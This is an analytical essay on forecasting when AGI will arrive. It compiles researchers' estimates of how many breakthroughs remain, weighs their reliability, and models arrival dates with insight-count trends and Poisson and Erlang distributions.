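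Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that deep learning would eventually be able to do everything. He thought this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", such as the transformer, and a massive increase in scale. In May 2023 he shortened his forecast from at least thirty to fifty years to between five and twenty, "without much confidence". The main change in between was the increase in scale, as nobody had published a string of new ideas as big as the transformer. He shortened his forecast so much because he had evidently underestimated the effect of scale.

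Sam Altman's count went from one to none. In November 2023 he told an audience at the Cambridge Union that AI needed another breakthrough and that pushing language models further would not reach AGI. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI had released its first reasoning model between the two statements, and Altman may have regarded that as the missing breakthrough. He may also have adopted a less demanding standard for AGI. At Cambridge he had talked about systems that could discover new physics, while OpenAI's traditional definition is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

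DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he saw no big blockers to AGI. He expected researchers to fix the remaining problems, including the lack of lasting memory, in ways that were already fairly clear. He put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar forecast at Davos in January 2025. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. He did not tie this forecast to any particular new idea.

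Several well-known researchers think something is missing but decline to say how many breakthroughs remain. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He expected problems that no one had met yet, which cannot be counted in advance. Bengio gave no count either when he told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI might come within two decades, or even a few years. He had long thought it was decades or centuries away.

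Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in five to 20 years. He later wrote in a post that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important will continue to be missing," which makes his count at least one. He did not describe the missing thing in any detail, apparently because his company is working on it.

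Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He mentioned several gaps, including continual learning and the ability to operate a computer, and based his estimate on how long such problems had usually taken to solve in his roughly fifteen years in the field. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, shortened his forecast in 2025 from about ten years to about five. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

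Gary Marcus has come closest to publishing a plan. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes four steps: systems that combine neural networks with symbols, large stores of knowledge, better tools for reasoning, and internal models of the world. He offered them as a route to robust AI, which he considered necessary for anything more general, so the four steps are a minimum for human-level AI.

| Who | When | Number still needed | Size of each | Endpoint | Date given |
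|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1972 | one or more | a "major stroke of genius" | all human intellectual abilities | 5 to 500 years |
| Deutsch | 2012 | perhaps one | among the best ideas ever | creating explanations as people do | — |
| Russell | 2019 | four, later about six | a conceptual breakthrough | human-level AI | about 80 years |
| Marcus | 2020 | at least four steps | — | robust AI, short of AGI | — |
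| Hinton | 2020 | "quite a few" | the transformer | everything people can do | 5 to 20 years (said in 2023) |
| Carmack | 2023 | about six | fits on the back of an envelope | early signs of AGI | 60% by 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 2023 | zero to two | the transformer | smarter than humanity | — |
| Bengio | 2023 | — | — | human-level AI | within 20 years, possibly a few |
| Legg | 2023 | none that he could see | — | what people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
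| Altman | 2023 | one | — | able to discover new physics | — |
| LeCun | 2024 | unknown | — | human-level AI | at least 10 years |
| Altman | 2025 | none | — | AGI as "traditionally understood" | — |
| Amodei | 2025 | — | — | better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2 to 3 years |
| Chollet | 2025 | — | — | no task easy for people and hard for AI | about 5 years |
| Karpathy | 2025 | — | — | any economically valuable task | about 10 years |
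| Sutskever | 2025 | at least one | — | learning as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | zero to two | the transformer or AlphaGo | all human cognitive abilities | about 2030 |

Hassabis is the only person in the table who gave a number of breakthroughs, a past advance to measure them by, and a date, all within a few months, so his claims are the easiest to check for consistency.

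### People who think AGI is already here

A count of zero can also mean that the work is finished. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both senior AI researchers, argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and hard to program, but later computers improved on a generality it already had. They thought the important step for AI was similarly the one from systems that do one task to systems that attempt almost any.

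The economist Tyler Cowen declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. He used no formal test and thought he could recognise AGI when he saw it. In *Nature* in February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, argued that existing models already qualify. One of their reasons was that critics expect AI to have a perfection and breadth that no individual person has.

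Some definitions of human-level AI set a standard that most people could not meet, and Hassabis's is especially demanding. The Free Press Journal describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Almost everyone alive would fail this test. Its results would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what a modern model is trained on. If the system failed, nobody could be sure whether it lacked an essential ability or had too little training data.

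Chollet sets a lower bar, but it is still demanding. He asks whether people can still invent a task that is easy for them but not for AI, and Astra's score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, can't settle that. Current models also lack continual learning, which an employer would expect of any new hire.

Martin and Halina pointed out that after the first atomic explosion in 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Researchers have not agreed on what would show that AGI has been achieved, so Cowen's count of zero remaining breakthroughs and Hassabis's count of one or two refer to different goals.

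### Hassabis from 2018 to 2026

Martin Ford interviewed 23 people, including Hassabis, for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, but only two let him print their names with their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. The average of the 18 answers was 2099. If Hassabis answered, his answer is among the anonymous ones.

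His own plan was much shorter than that average. He told Patel in February 2024 that when he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, they thought of it as a twenty-year project, which would end in 2030, and that he believed it was on track.

| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Calendar years | Breakthroughs needed | Average gap if all must come one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 10 years | about 2034 | two or three | 3 to 5 years |
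| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 | — | — |
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 | — | — |
| July 2025 | 50% within 5 years | 2030 | — | — |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2036 | one or two | 2½ to 10 years |
| April 2026 | about 4 years | about 2030 | even odds of none; otherwise one or two | 2 to 4 years, if any are needed |
| May 2026 | 3 to 4 years | 2029–2030 | — | — |
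| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 | — | 1 to 3 years, if one or two remain |

The October 2024 entry comes from press reports of a remark, so it deserves less weight than the interviews.

Hassabis's estimates have moved later as well as closer. In January 2025 he told Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was probably three to five years away, and two months later he told reporters in London that it was five to ten. This helps explain why accounts of his October 2026 forecast conflict. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he shortened an earlier estimate of three to five years, but also that he had said five to ten as recently as December 2025. The Free Press Journal places the three-to-five estimate earlier in 2026 and calls the exact sequence disputed. The interviews mostly resolve this, because his answer in April and May was "around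 2030", which was then three to five years away, though he had not given that answer in January.

An estimate of the years remaining also falls as time passes. Three to five years from January 2025 means 2028 to 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. His dates therefore barely changed over those 21 months, even though "two to three years" sounds much sooner than "three to five years."

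Between December 2025 and October 2026 he moved the early end of his range from about 2030 to late 2028, a year or two sooner, and the late end from the mid-2030s to 2029, about six years sooner. He had mostly dropped the scenarios in which AGI takes a long time, which are the ones where researchers need a big new idea and struggle to find it.

His count also fell, if the 2024 reports are accurate, from two or three to one or two, and then to even odds of none. In April, his average number of missing breakthroughs was between a half and one. He gave no count in October, so a forecaster has to infer it. If two advances as big as the transformer were still missing, researchers would have to find one every twelve to eighteen months and then build the finished system instantly. If building took a year, they would have to find one every six to twelve months. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances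 of that size have come about once a decade.

Hassabis most likely now thinks that such a breakthrough is probably not needed. Tom's Guide links his growing confidence partly to progress with AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools and are largely an extension of existing methods. He may instead have come to count smaller advances, or he may expect AI itself to speed up the research. His published remarks do not show which explanation is right. He never gave the January count and the October date together, so a forecaster who combines them will get an arrival rate that he has not endorsed.

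Hassabis's date has been unusually stable, hardly moving from 2030 in the sixteen years since he co-founded DeepMind, which suggests that AI has advanced about as fast as he expected. By contrast, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved back sixteen years in eight.

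It also suggests that the date came before the count. Similarly, Legg traces his interest in AGI forecasts to reading Kurzweil in about 2001, and by 2011 he had published a probability distribution for AGI with a mean of 2028. Kurzweil based his forecasts on the growth of computing power, and nobody in 2011 could have reached a date by listing the flaws of language models. For both men, "one or two breakthroughs" or "no big blockers" seems to describe the work left before a date they already held, so the count shouldn't be treated as independent evidence for the date.

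### How far to trust these statements

Some famous forecasts are misquotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled a robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Other quotations are accurate but misleading. Many histories quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser often found such discrepancies when he compared old forecasts with their sources.

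Russell describes a similar experience in *Human Compatible*. At a meeting in Davos in 2015, he said off the record that AI would probably overtake human abilities within his children's lifetime. Within hours, a British newspaper published his remark with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about sociopathic machines overrunning the human race.

Incentives are harder to correct for, because they can bias a count in either direction. The heads of big laboratories raise money on the promise that present methods will get to AGI soon. The definition of AGI can also have financial consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into their contract, and since October 2025 a panel of independent experts has had to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it has arrived. Hassabis has another motive as well. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments,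 economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

Researchers who say an idea is missing often run companies that are looking for it. Sutskever, Carmack, Chollet and LeCun have all founded one. They could still be right, and they may well have started the companies because they believed an idea was missing. But an investor choosing between them and OpenAI would want to know how many breakthroughs remain, so each side has a financial interest in its answer.

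People close to a breakthrough do not always see it coming. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave uranium only a one-in-ten chance of sustaining a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they support his argument, and many other forecasts, including Good's, were too early. Still, Wilbur's estimate was twenty-five times too long even though he worked on the problem daily, so a researcher's sense that an idea is far off is weak evidence that it is.

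Many of these numbers were not meant as careful estimates. The figure of 1.7 Einsteins is not suitable for calculation, and Yudkowsky called his own count a wild guess. In conversation, people often say "one or two" when they mean a few and are hopeful. Hassabis said "maybe one or two" in January. His April answer is better evidence because he gave odds of fifty-fifty, which shows he had at least considered that he might be wrong.

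The seventeen rows in the table of counts represent fewer than seventeen independent opinions. Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory. Sutskever and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, where Karpathy and Amodei worked, and Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind. Muehlhauser found the same pattern in an older collection of forecasts, where about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one tight-knit group of futurists and a single series of interviews. When Hassabis and Legg both name a year close to 2030, a forecaster should give the two estimates little more weight than one.

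## What counts as one breakthrough, and how often they have come

Demis Hassabis counts one or two missing breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo. To turn that count into a date, a forecaster needs to know how often advances of that size arrive.

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten contains a short list of landmark discoveries on the road to modern language models.

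| Landmark | Year | Years since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | — |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 8 to 17 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 43 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7 |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 5 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 2 |

The multi-layer perceptron is a neural network with extra layers between its input and output, which let it represent patterns that a single-layer network cannot.

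There have been three landmarks in the sixteen years since 2010, or about one every five years, but none as large as the transformer in the nine years since it appeared. Hassabis's upper count is two advances the size of the transformer, and two of the three landmarks behind the five-year rate are smaller than that, so there is no basis for combining his count with that rate to predict the second breakthrough in about 2036.

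Nine years without another advance like the transformer is good evidence that such advances don't come as often as every three years, but only weak evidence against a slower rate, such as one every nine years. If they came at random times, once every three years on average, the chance of seeing none in nine years would be 5%. If they came once every nine years on average, it would be 37%.

The five-year figure is also imprecise. If three events occur at random in sixteen years, the 95% confidence interval for their average rate runs from one every two years to one every 26 years. This range takes the list of breakthroughs as given, though not everyone accepts it.

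Chain-of-thought reasoning is the main disputed entry. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, argues that long trained chains of thought have probably sped up AI progress in general. If an advance that changes the pace of the whole field counts as being as big as the transformer, there has been one breakthrough of that size in nine years. But a chapter of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is titled "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed". Inference scaling means using more computing power while a model answers, which long chains of thought make possible.

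### The size of the transformer

One way to measure an idea is by how much more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training language models with and without particular innovations. It compared the transformer with long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it.

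Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than the LSTM in a small training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If the trend continues up to 10²³ calculations, the gain from modern methods would be more than 20,000-fold.

Most of the 20,000 comes from two innovations, the transformer and "Chinchilla rebalancing", which is named after a 2022 DeepMind model. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. MIT FutureTech reports that most of the other innovations it tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

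The resulting list differs from Alexander's. His omits Chinchilla rebalancing, while human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning don't appear in the experiments, which measured only how well a model predicts text. The transformer is the only recent advance that is large on both lists.

The experiments also show that the gain from an idea can grow after its discovery. Someone who had tested the transformer only in the smallest runs would have seen a useful sixfold improvement and might not have called it a breakthrough. An idea from 2024 or 2025 could be in the same position now, so the count of no breakthroughs in nine years may look wrong in 2030.

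Epoch AI points out that the researchers trained models with at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extending the trend to 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's gain at only a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. For multi-query attention, a later refinement that makes transformers cheaper to run, it gives a factor of about 1, meaning no gain in training.

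The compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year, so if the transformer's gain was 10 to 50 times, it replaced two or three years of growth, and if it was 20,000 times, it replaced about seven. Under either estimate, a developer with unlimited chips could in principle have done without the transformer, but it counts as a breakthrough because nobody had, or could have bought, enough chips.

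### The Median Group's straight line

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, tried to forecast AGI by counting insights. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources, and it assumed that AGI would need new ones. Its list goes back to China's Han Dynasty, about two thousand years ago, according to the forum post *More Insight Timelines*.

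A list of breakthroughs needs a minimum level of significance, or it would include every technical paper. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the Median Group estimated the rate of breakthroughs from discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM. The group then fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, in effect assuming that the field finds the same number of insights every year.

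The rate alone isn't enough to predict a date, because nobody knows how many insights AGI needs. The Median Group therefore asked what share of them researchers had already found. Suppose, for simplicity, that the count of insights was zero in 1945 and has grown at a constant rate since. If researchers had found a share p of the necessary insights by 2018, 73 years later, finding the rest at the same pace would take another 73 × (1/p − 1) years.

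| Share found by 2018 | Further years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2022 |
| 90% | 8 | 2026 |
| 80% | 18 | 2036 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 5% | 1,387 | 3405 |

A list of forty insights and a list of four hundred give the same date, as long as both grow steadily and the forecaster believes the same share of insights has been found. The model is therefore less sensitive than a simple count to how big an advance must be to count as one insight, although few people have any intuition about what share of all LSTM-sized insights has been found.

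Users of the model can enter their own beliefs about the share or use a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth because it allows for a few enormous values. Here it describes the ratio of all necessary insights to those already found. The chance that this ratio exceeds x is x^(−α), where the user chooses α. A smaller α makes very large ratios more likely.

Epoch AI interpreted the model as giving a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050, 10% by 2060 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000.

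Setting α to about 0.23 in the simplified version above gives results close to all of these. By 2050, for instance, the linear trend covers 105 years instead of 73, so researchers have 1.44 times as many insights as in 2018. The chance that this is enough is 1 − 1.44^(−0.23), or 8%. By 2100 they have 2.12 times as many, which gives 16%.

The same α implies an 85% chance that researchers had found less than half of the necessary insights by 2018, and an even chance that they had found less than 5%. The median date, which falls after 3000, follows almost entirely from that belief, and the historical list, which took most of the work, contributes only the pace of discovery.

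Someone could defend the belief because nobody in 2018 knew how far away AGI was, and a distribution should allow for very long waits. John McCarthy's upper limit of five hundred years came from similar modesty. Epoch AI thinks the long tails of such models most likely correspond to futures in which AGI requires several breakthroughs that nobody foresees. But the model ignores what AI systems can do. It would give the same 8% for 2050 whether the best systems of 2018 could barely finish a sentence or could already do most office work.

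### Testing the line

Epoch AI gave two reasons to doubt that breakthroughs will keep coming at a constant pace. Researchers may have already found the easy insights, which would slow the pace, or more money and better tools may speed it up.

Alexander's landmarks are a rough check, although they are far fewer and larger than the Median Group's insights. Four came between 1945 and 2018, or about one every 18 years, and two more have come in the eight years since. If the earlier rate had held, the chance of two or more in eight years would be about 7%. That suggests acceleration, but people tend to give recent advances more weight than older ones. One fewer recent entry on the list would also remove most of the evidence.

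Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a list made today would miss whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept to themselves. The Median Group could see nearly everything important up to 2018 because researchers published it. In a post on discoveries made with language models, METR (2026) suggested that AI companies may be keeping algorithmic progress confidential, and noted that hard-to-track discoveries make any acceleration less visible.

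The line's start date matters too. If a list reaches back to the Han Dynasty but becomes steady only after 1945, the pace must have risen sharply at some point. If it rose when universities and governments began to pay for computer science, it could rise again now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

So far no event has contradicted the forecast. A model that gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2030 gives it a 2% to 3% chance by 2026, and most people agree that it hasn't arrived. But the forecast deliberately left out computing power, and much of the progress since 2018 came from scaling. Most forecasters now think the forecast is far too slow. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2039 in October 2022. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system.

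Epoch AI's staff put little trust in the model even when the review came out. Eight of them divided their trust among five forecasting models and gave this one 3% on average, although one person gave it 15%. They gave half to a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared the computing power needed to train an AI with estimates for the human brain and for evolution. Her median forecast was 2052.

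AGI could still be far off. 80,000 Hours discusses four reasons why, and contrasts the year's jump in AI revenue and OpenAI's results in mathematics with AI's continuing difficulty in running a business. Someone who believes that several LSTM-sized insights are missing can accept the Median Group's estimate of how fast insights arrive without accepting its median date for AGI. If researchers had 80% of the insights in 2018, extending the same line gives AGI in 2036.

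### Years, researchers or computing power

Counting breakthroughs per year ignores the number of researchers, which is much larger than it used to be. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

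Chip density grew at a steady rate because more and more researchers worked on it as further gains became harder. Any steady trend in AI's history could hide growing difficulty in the same way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each large breakthrough takes twice as much research as the one before, and that the amount of research done each year doubles every five years. Breakthroughs then arrive exactly five years apart while both trends last. If annual research stops growing, the next breakthrough takes about seven years, the one after that fourteen, and the next twenty-nine. A forecaster who looked only at the dates of past breakthroughs would have had no warning of this slowdown.

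Alexander argues that as ideas get harder, fields usually attract enough people to keep the time between advances about the same. Epoch AI's estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces in AI software are very uncertain. Alexander's view is a reasonable default, but it depends on the workforce continuing to grow.

More researchers also help less if they are all waiting for the same chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 they told Dwarkesh Patel that a forecaster should ask how many core abilities AI still lacks and how much computing power the earlier ones took.

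Besiroglu listed three abilities that AI had gained in about ten years, or roughly one every three years. Systems first mastered complex games such as Go, then language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. Over roughly the same period, the computing power of the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, starting from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012. That is about a thousandfold increase for each ability.

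He suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images, sound and text together as people do. If abilities arrive at a steady rate, all three would be in place by about 2034. If each needs another thousandfold increase in computing power, the three together require nine more factors of ten. Besiroglu thought the world could manage three or four before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable fraction of its output. That would be enough for one ability, and the others would have to wait for much cheaper chips or a much larger economy.

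Erdil put the automation of everything a remote worker does at about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it a few years sooner. Unlike Hassabis, they were counting abilities.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that new ideas depend on computing power because most important software innovations take large experiments to discover and seem to work only at large scale. The LSTM comparison supports the claim that they work only at large scale. If he is right, a slowdown in chips would delay ideas as well as scaling. He gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and his median was about twenty years.

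Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned a similar view into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that spending on computing power also leads to better algorithms. Computing power and the length of the tasks AI can do had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their assumptions, task length must then grow in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in computing power would delay later milestones.

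We can't tell from the record whether their assumption is right, because computing power, researchers and money all grew together, so a forecaster can attribute new abilities to any of them. An Epoch AI article reports that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training runs, which it attributes mainly to better training data. This is one piece of evidence against relying on computing power alone.

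Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch AI forecaster, was more hopeful. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he argued that AI progressed quickly in games, language and mathematics once researchers applied the right approach to each, and that independent action could be next. Erdil answered that those successes came while computing power grew a billionfold in a decade, which may not happen again.

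Events since April 2025 have so far favoured Barnett. METR has measured AI completing much longer tasks, at least in software. Besiroglu had told Patel he would change his mind substantially if an AI finished an arbitrary video game released after its training ended, with no tutorials to learn from. ARC-AGI-3 is a smaller version of that test, and Astra's scores on it count in Barnett's favour, but a full-length commercial game would take far longer and early mistakes would do more harm.

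Becker has also changed his view. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he still thinks slower growth in computing power would slow AI, but he now leans towards expecting remarkable milestones before any slowdown has time to matter.

If you expect one more breakthrough before 2030, it makes little difference whether you measure the rate of breakthroughs per year, per researcher or per unit of computing power, because time, researchers and computing power are still growing together. The choice matters a great deal if you expect four, because most of them would come after about 2030, when 80,000 Hours expects chips, money and staff to hit limits. A rate per calendar year from the 2010s would then be too fast.

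### Lists made afterwards

People list breakthroughs after they know which ideas succeeded. Alexander chose his landmarks because they led to language models, so his list is empty between 1967 and 2010. The timeline on the Thalesians wiki has many entries in that gap, including random decision forests and support-vector machines, two methods for classifying data, in 1995 and the LSTM in 1997. Researchers in those years would have counted support-vector machines as a breakthrough, and for a while many preferred them to neural networks.

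If AGI turns out to need an idea from another branch of the field, a future historian will list different breakthroughs, with different gaps between them. No one, including Alexander, can know yet whether the 43 empty years really lacked a breakthrough. The European Commission's *AI History Timeline* acknowledges that sources available online inspired its selection, which shows how loose the process is.

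The dates on these lists also depend on which stage of an idea's development is counted. Alexander puts training on human feedback in 2022, when it produced chatbots the public could use, but Paul Christiano and colleagues published the basic method in 2017. He puts deep learning in 2010, decades after its main ideas appeared. His dates mark when an idea started to work at scale, so the gaps between them already include much of the time needed to build something with it. A forecaster who takes a rate from Alexander's list and then adds several years for scaling up counts part of that delay twice.

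Hindsight also makes solved problems look small. Patel remarked that reasoning had seemed complicated, but a little extra training, using perhaps 1% of the computing power, produced it. Besiroglu replied that someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and many improvements to make the model fast enough to train. He expected that in a few years, getting models to act independently would look simple too, after years of work that nobody would remember as a breakthrough.

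People overrate advances just as often as they underrate them. Erdil recalled how impressive AlphaZero seemed. This DeepMind program learned Go and chess without human examples, but when people tried to apply the approach to mathematics and other fields, it didn't work very well. A list of breakthroughs written in 2018 might have ranked AlphaZero above the transformer.

Progress toward AGI may not consist of distinct ideas that can be counted. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that AGI will come through a long, slow grind, and that people looking back will find no key insights. Recent progress gives this some support. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, use fairly similar algorithms, and Epoch AI attributes much of the enormous difference in their efficiency to cleaner and better-chosen training data. Thousands of people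 did that work in small steps. Anyone estimating how often breakthroughs come has to decide whether to count it as several breakthroughs or none.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell thinks nobody can foresee when a breakthrough will come. In a getAbstract interview, he agreed that human-level AI was several breakthroughs away but added that "these breakthroughs can happen overnight." For example, on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, declared that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. The next day, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others.

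The story, like Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast, is a reason not to treat an expert's doubts as evidence of a long wait. Opinions in AI can change nearly as fast. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that he had completely reversed his view two months later.

The example is limited evidence about dates, though. Russell, like Yudkowsky, picked a case in which the expert was wrong. Szilard's idea was also only a beginning. When he had it in 1933, he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction. Chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942, nine years after his idea.

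Events that can't be predicted individually can still happen at a predictable rate. Around 1900, Rutherford found that a radioactive gas given off by thorium loses half its activity about every minute. No physicist can say when a particular atom will decay, but the average is extremely reliable because even a tiny sample contains billions of identical atoms. Alexander's list has only three entries since 2010, and no two are alike. A forecaster can still use an average such as one every five years, but has to treat that average as uncertain.

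## From a count and a rate to a spread of dates

The simplest way to turn a count into dates is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Under this assumption, a field that has gone nine years without a breakthrough isn't "due" for one, just as a radioactive atom that has lasted an hour is no more likely to decay in the next minute than it was in the first.

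Research doesn't quite work like this, because ideas build on earlier ones. But the model requires only one number besides the count, the arrival rate λ (lambda), and a forecaster can then replace the unrealistic assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the field finds one breakthrough every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. That is roughly the pace of Scott Alexander's landmarks since 2010. The rate and the dates that follow from it are only illustrations.

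If each of the 60 months in the next five years has a 1-in-60 chance of producing the breakthrough, the chance that all 60 pass without it is (59/60)^60, or 36.5%. Counting in days instead gives 36.8%, and shorter steps bring the figure closer to e^(−1), also about 36.8%, where e is about 2.718. The breakthrough therefore has a 63% chance of arriving within five years. In general, at a rate of λ breakthroughs per year, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). The median wait here is 3.5 years, less than the average of five.

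### Several breakthroughs in a row

Now suppose AGI needs k breakthroughs and researchers find them one after another. AGI hasn't arrived after t years if they have found fewer than k. In a Poisson process, the chance of exactly n arrivals in t years is e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Adding up the chances of 0, 1 and so on up to k − 1 arrivals, and subtracting the total from one, gives the chance that all k have arrived:

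P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

This is the Erlang distribution. If two breakthroughs remain and they arrive at an average rate of one every five years, λt is 1 after five years. The chance of having found neither by then is 37%, and the chance of having found exactly one is also 37%, which leaves 26% for having found both.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10th percentile | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
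|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 19 years | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 5 | 12 years | 23.4 years | 40 years | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |

Needing two breakthroughs instead of one greatly lowers the chance of AGI within five years but only slightly lowers the chance within twenty. Needing five practically rules out AGI within five years.

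The spread of dates also grows more slowly than the average wait. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical outcome falls from the average, is the average gap multiplied by the square root of k. This equals the average wait for one breakthrough, but is less than half the average wait for five. If AGI needed exactly 100 breakthroughs, with an average gap of five years, the formula would give 500 years, plus or minus 50, a surprisingly precise forecast. So anyone who thinks AGI is many breakthroughs away but is very unsure of the date must be unsure about the count or the rate.

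### An uncertain rate

Three landmarks in sixteen years are thin evidence for a rate. A forecaster should consider many possible rates and give more weight to those that fit the record better, but the result depends on what the forecaster believed before looking at the record.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explained why this rule fails for events spread over time. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while a colleague who counts each year as a trial gets 52%.

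Their solution is to start with beliefs that don't depend on the unit of time, giving each rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. A rate between once a year and once a decade is then as plausible, in advance, as one between once a decade and once a century. After S arrivals in T years, beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution with average S/T, which gets narrower relative to that average as S grows. The chance of no arrival in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

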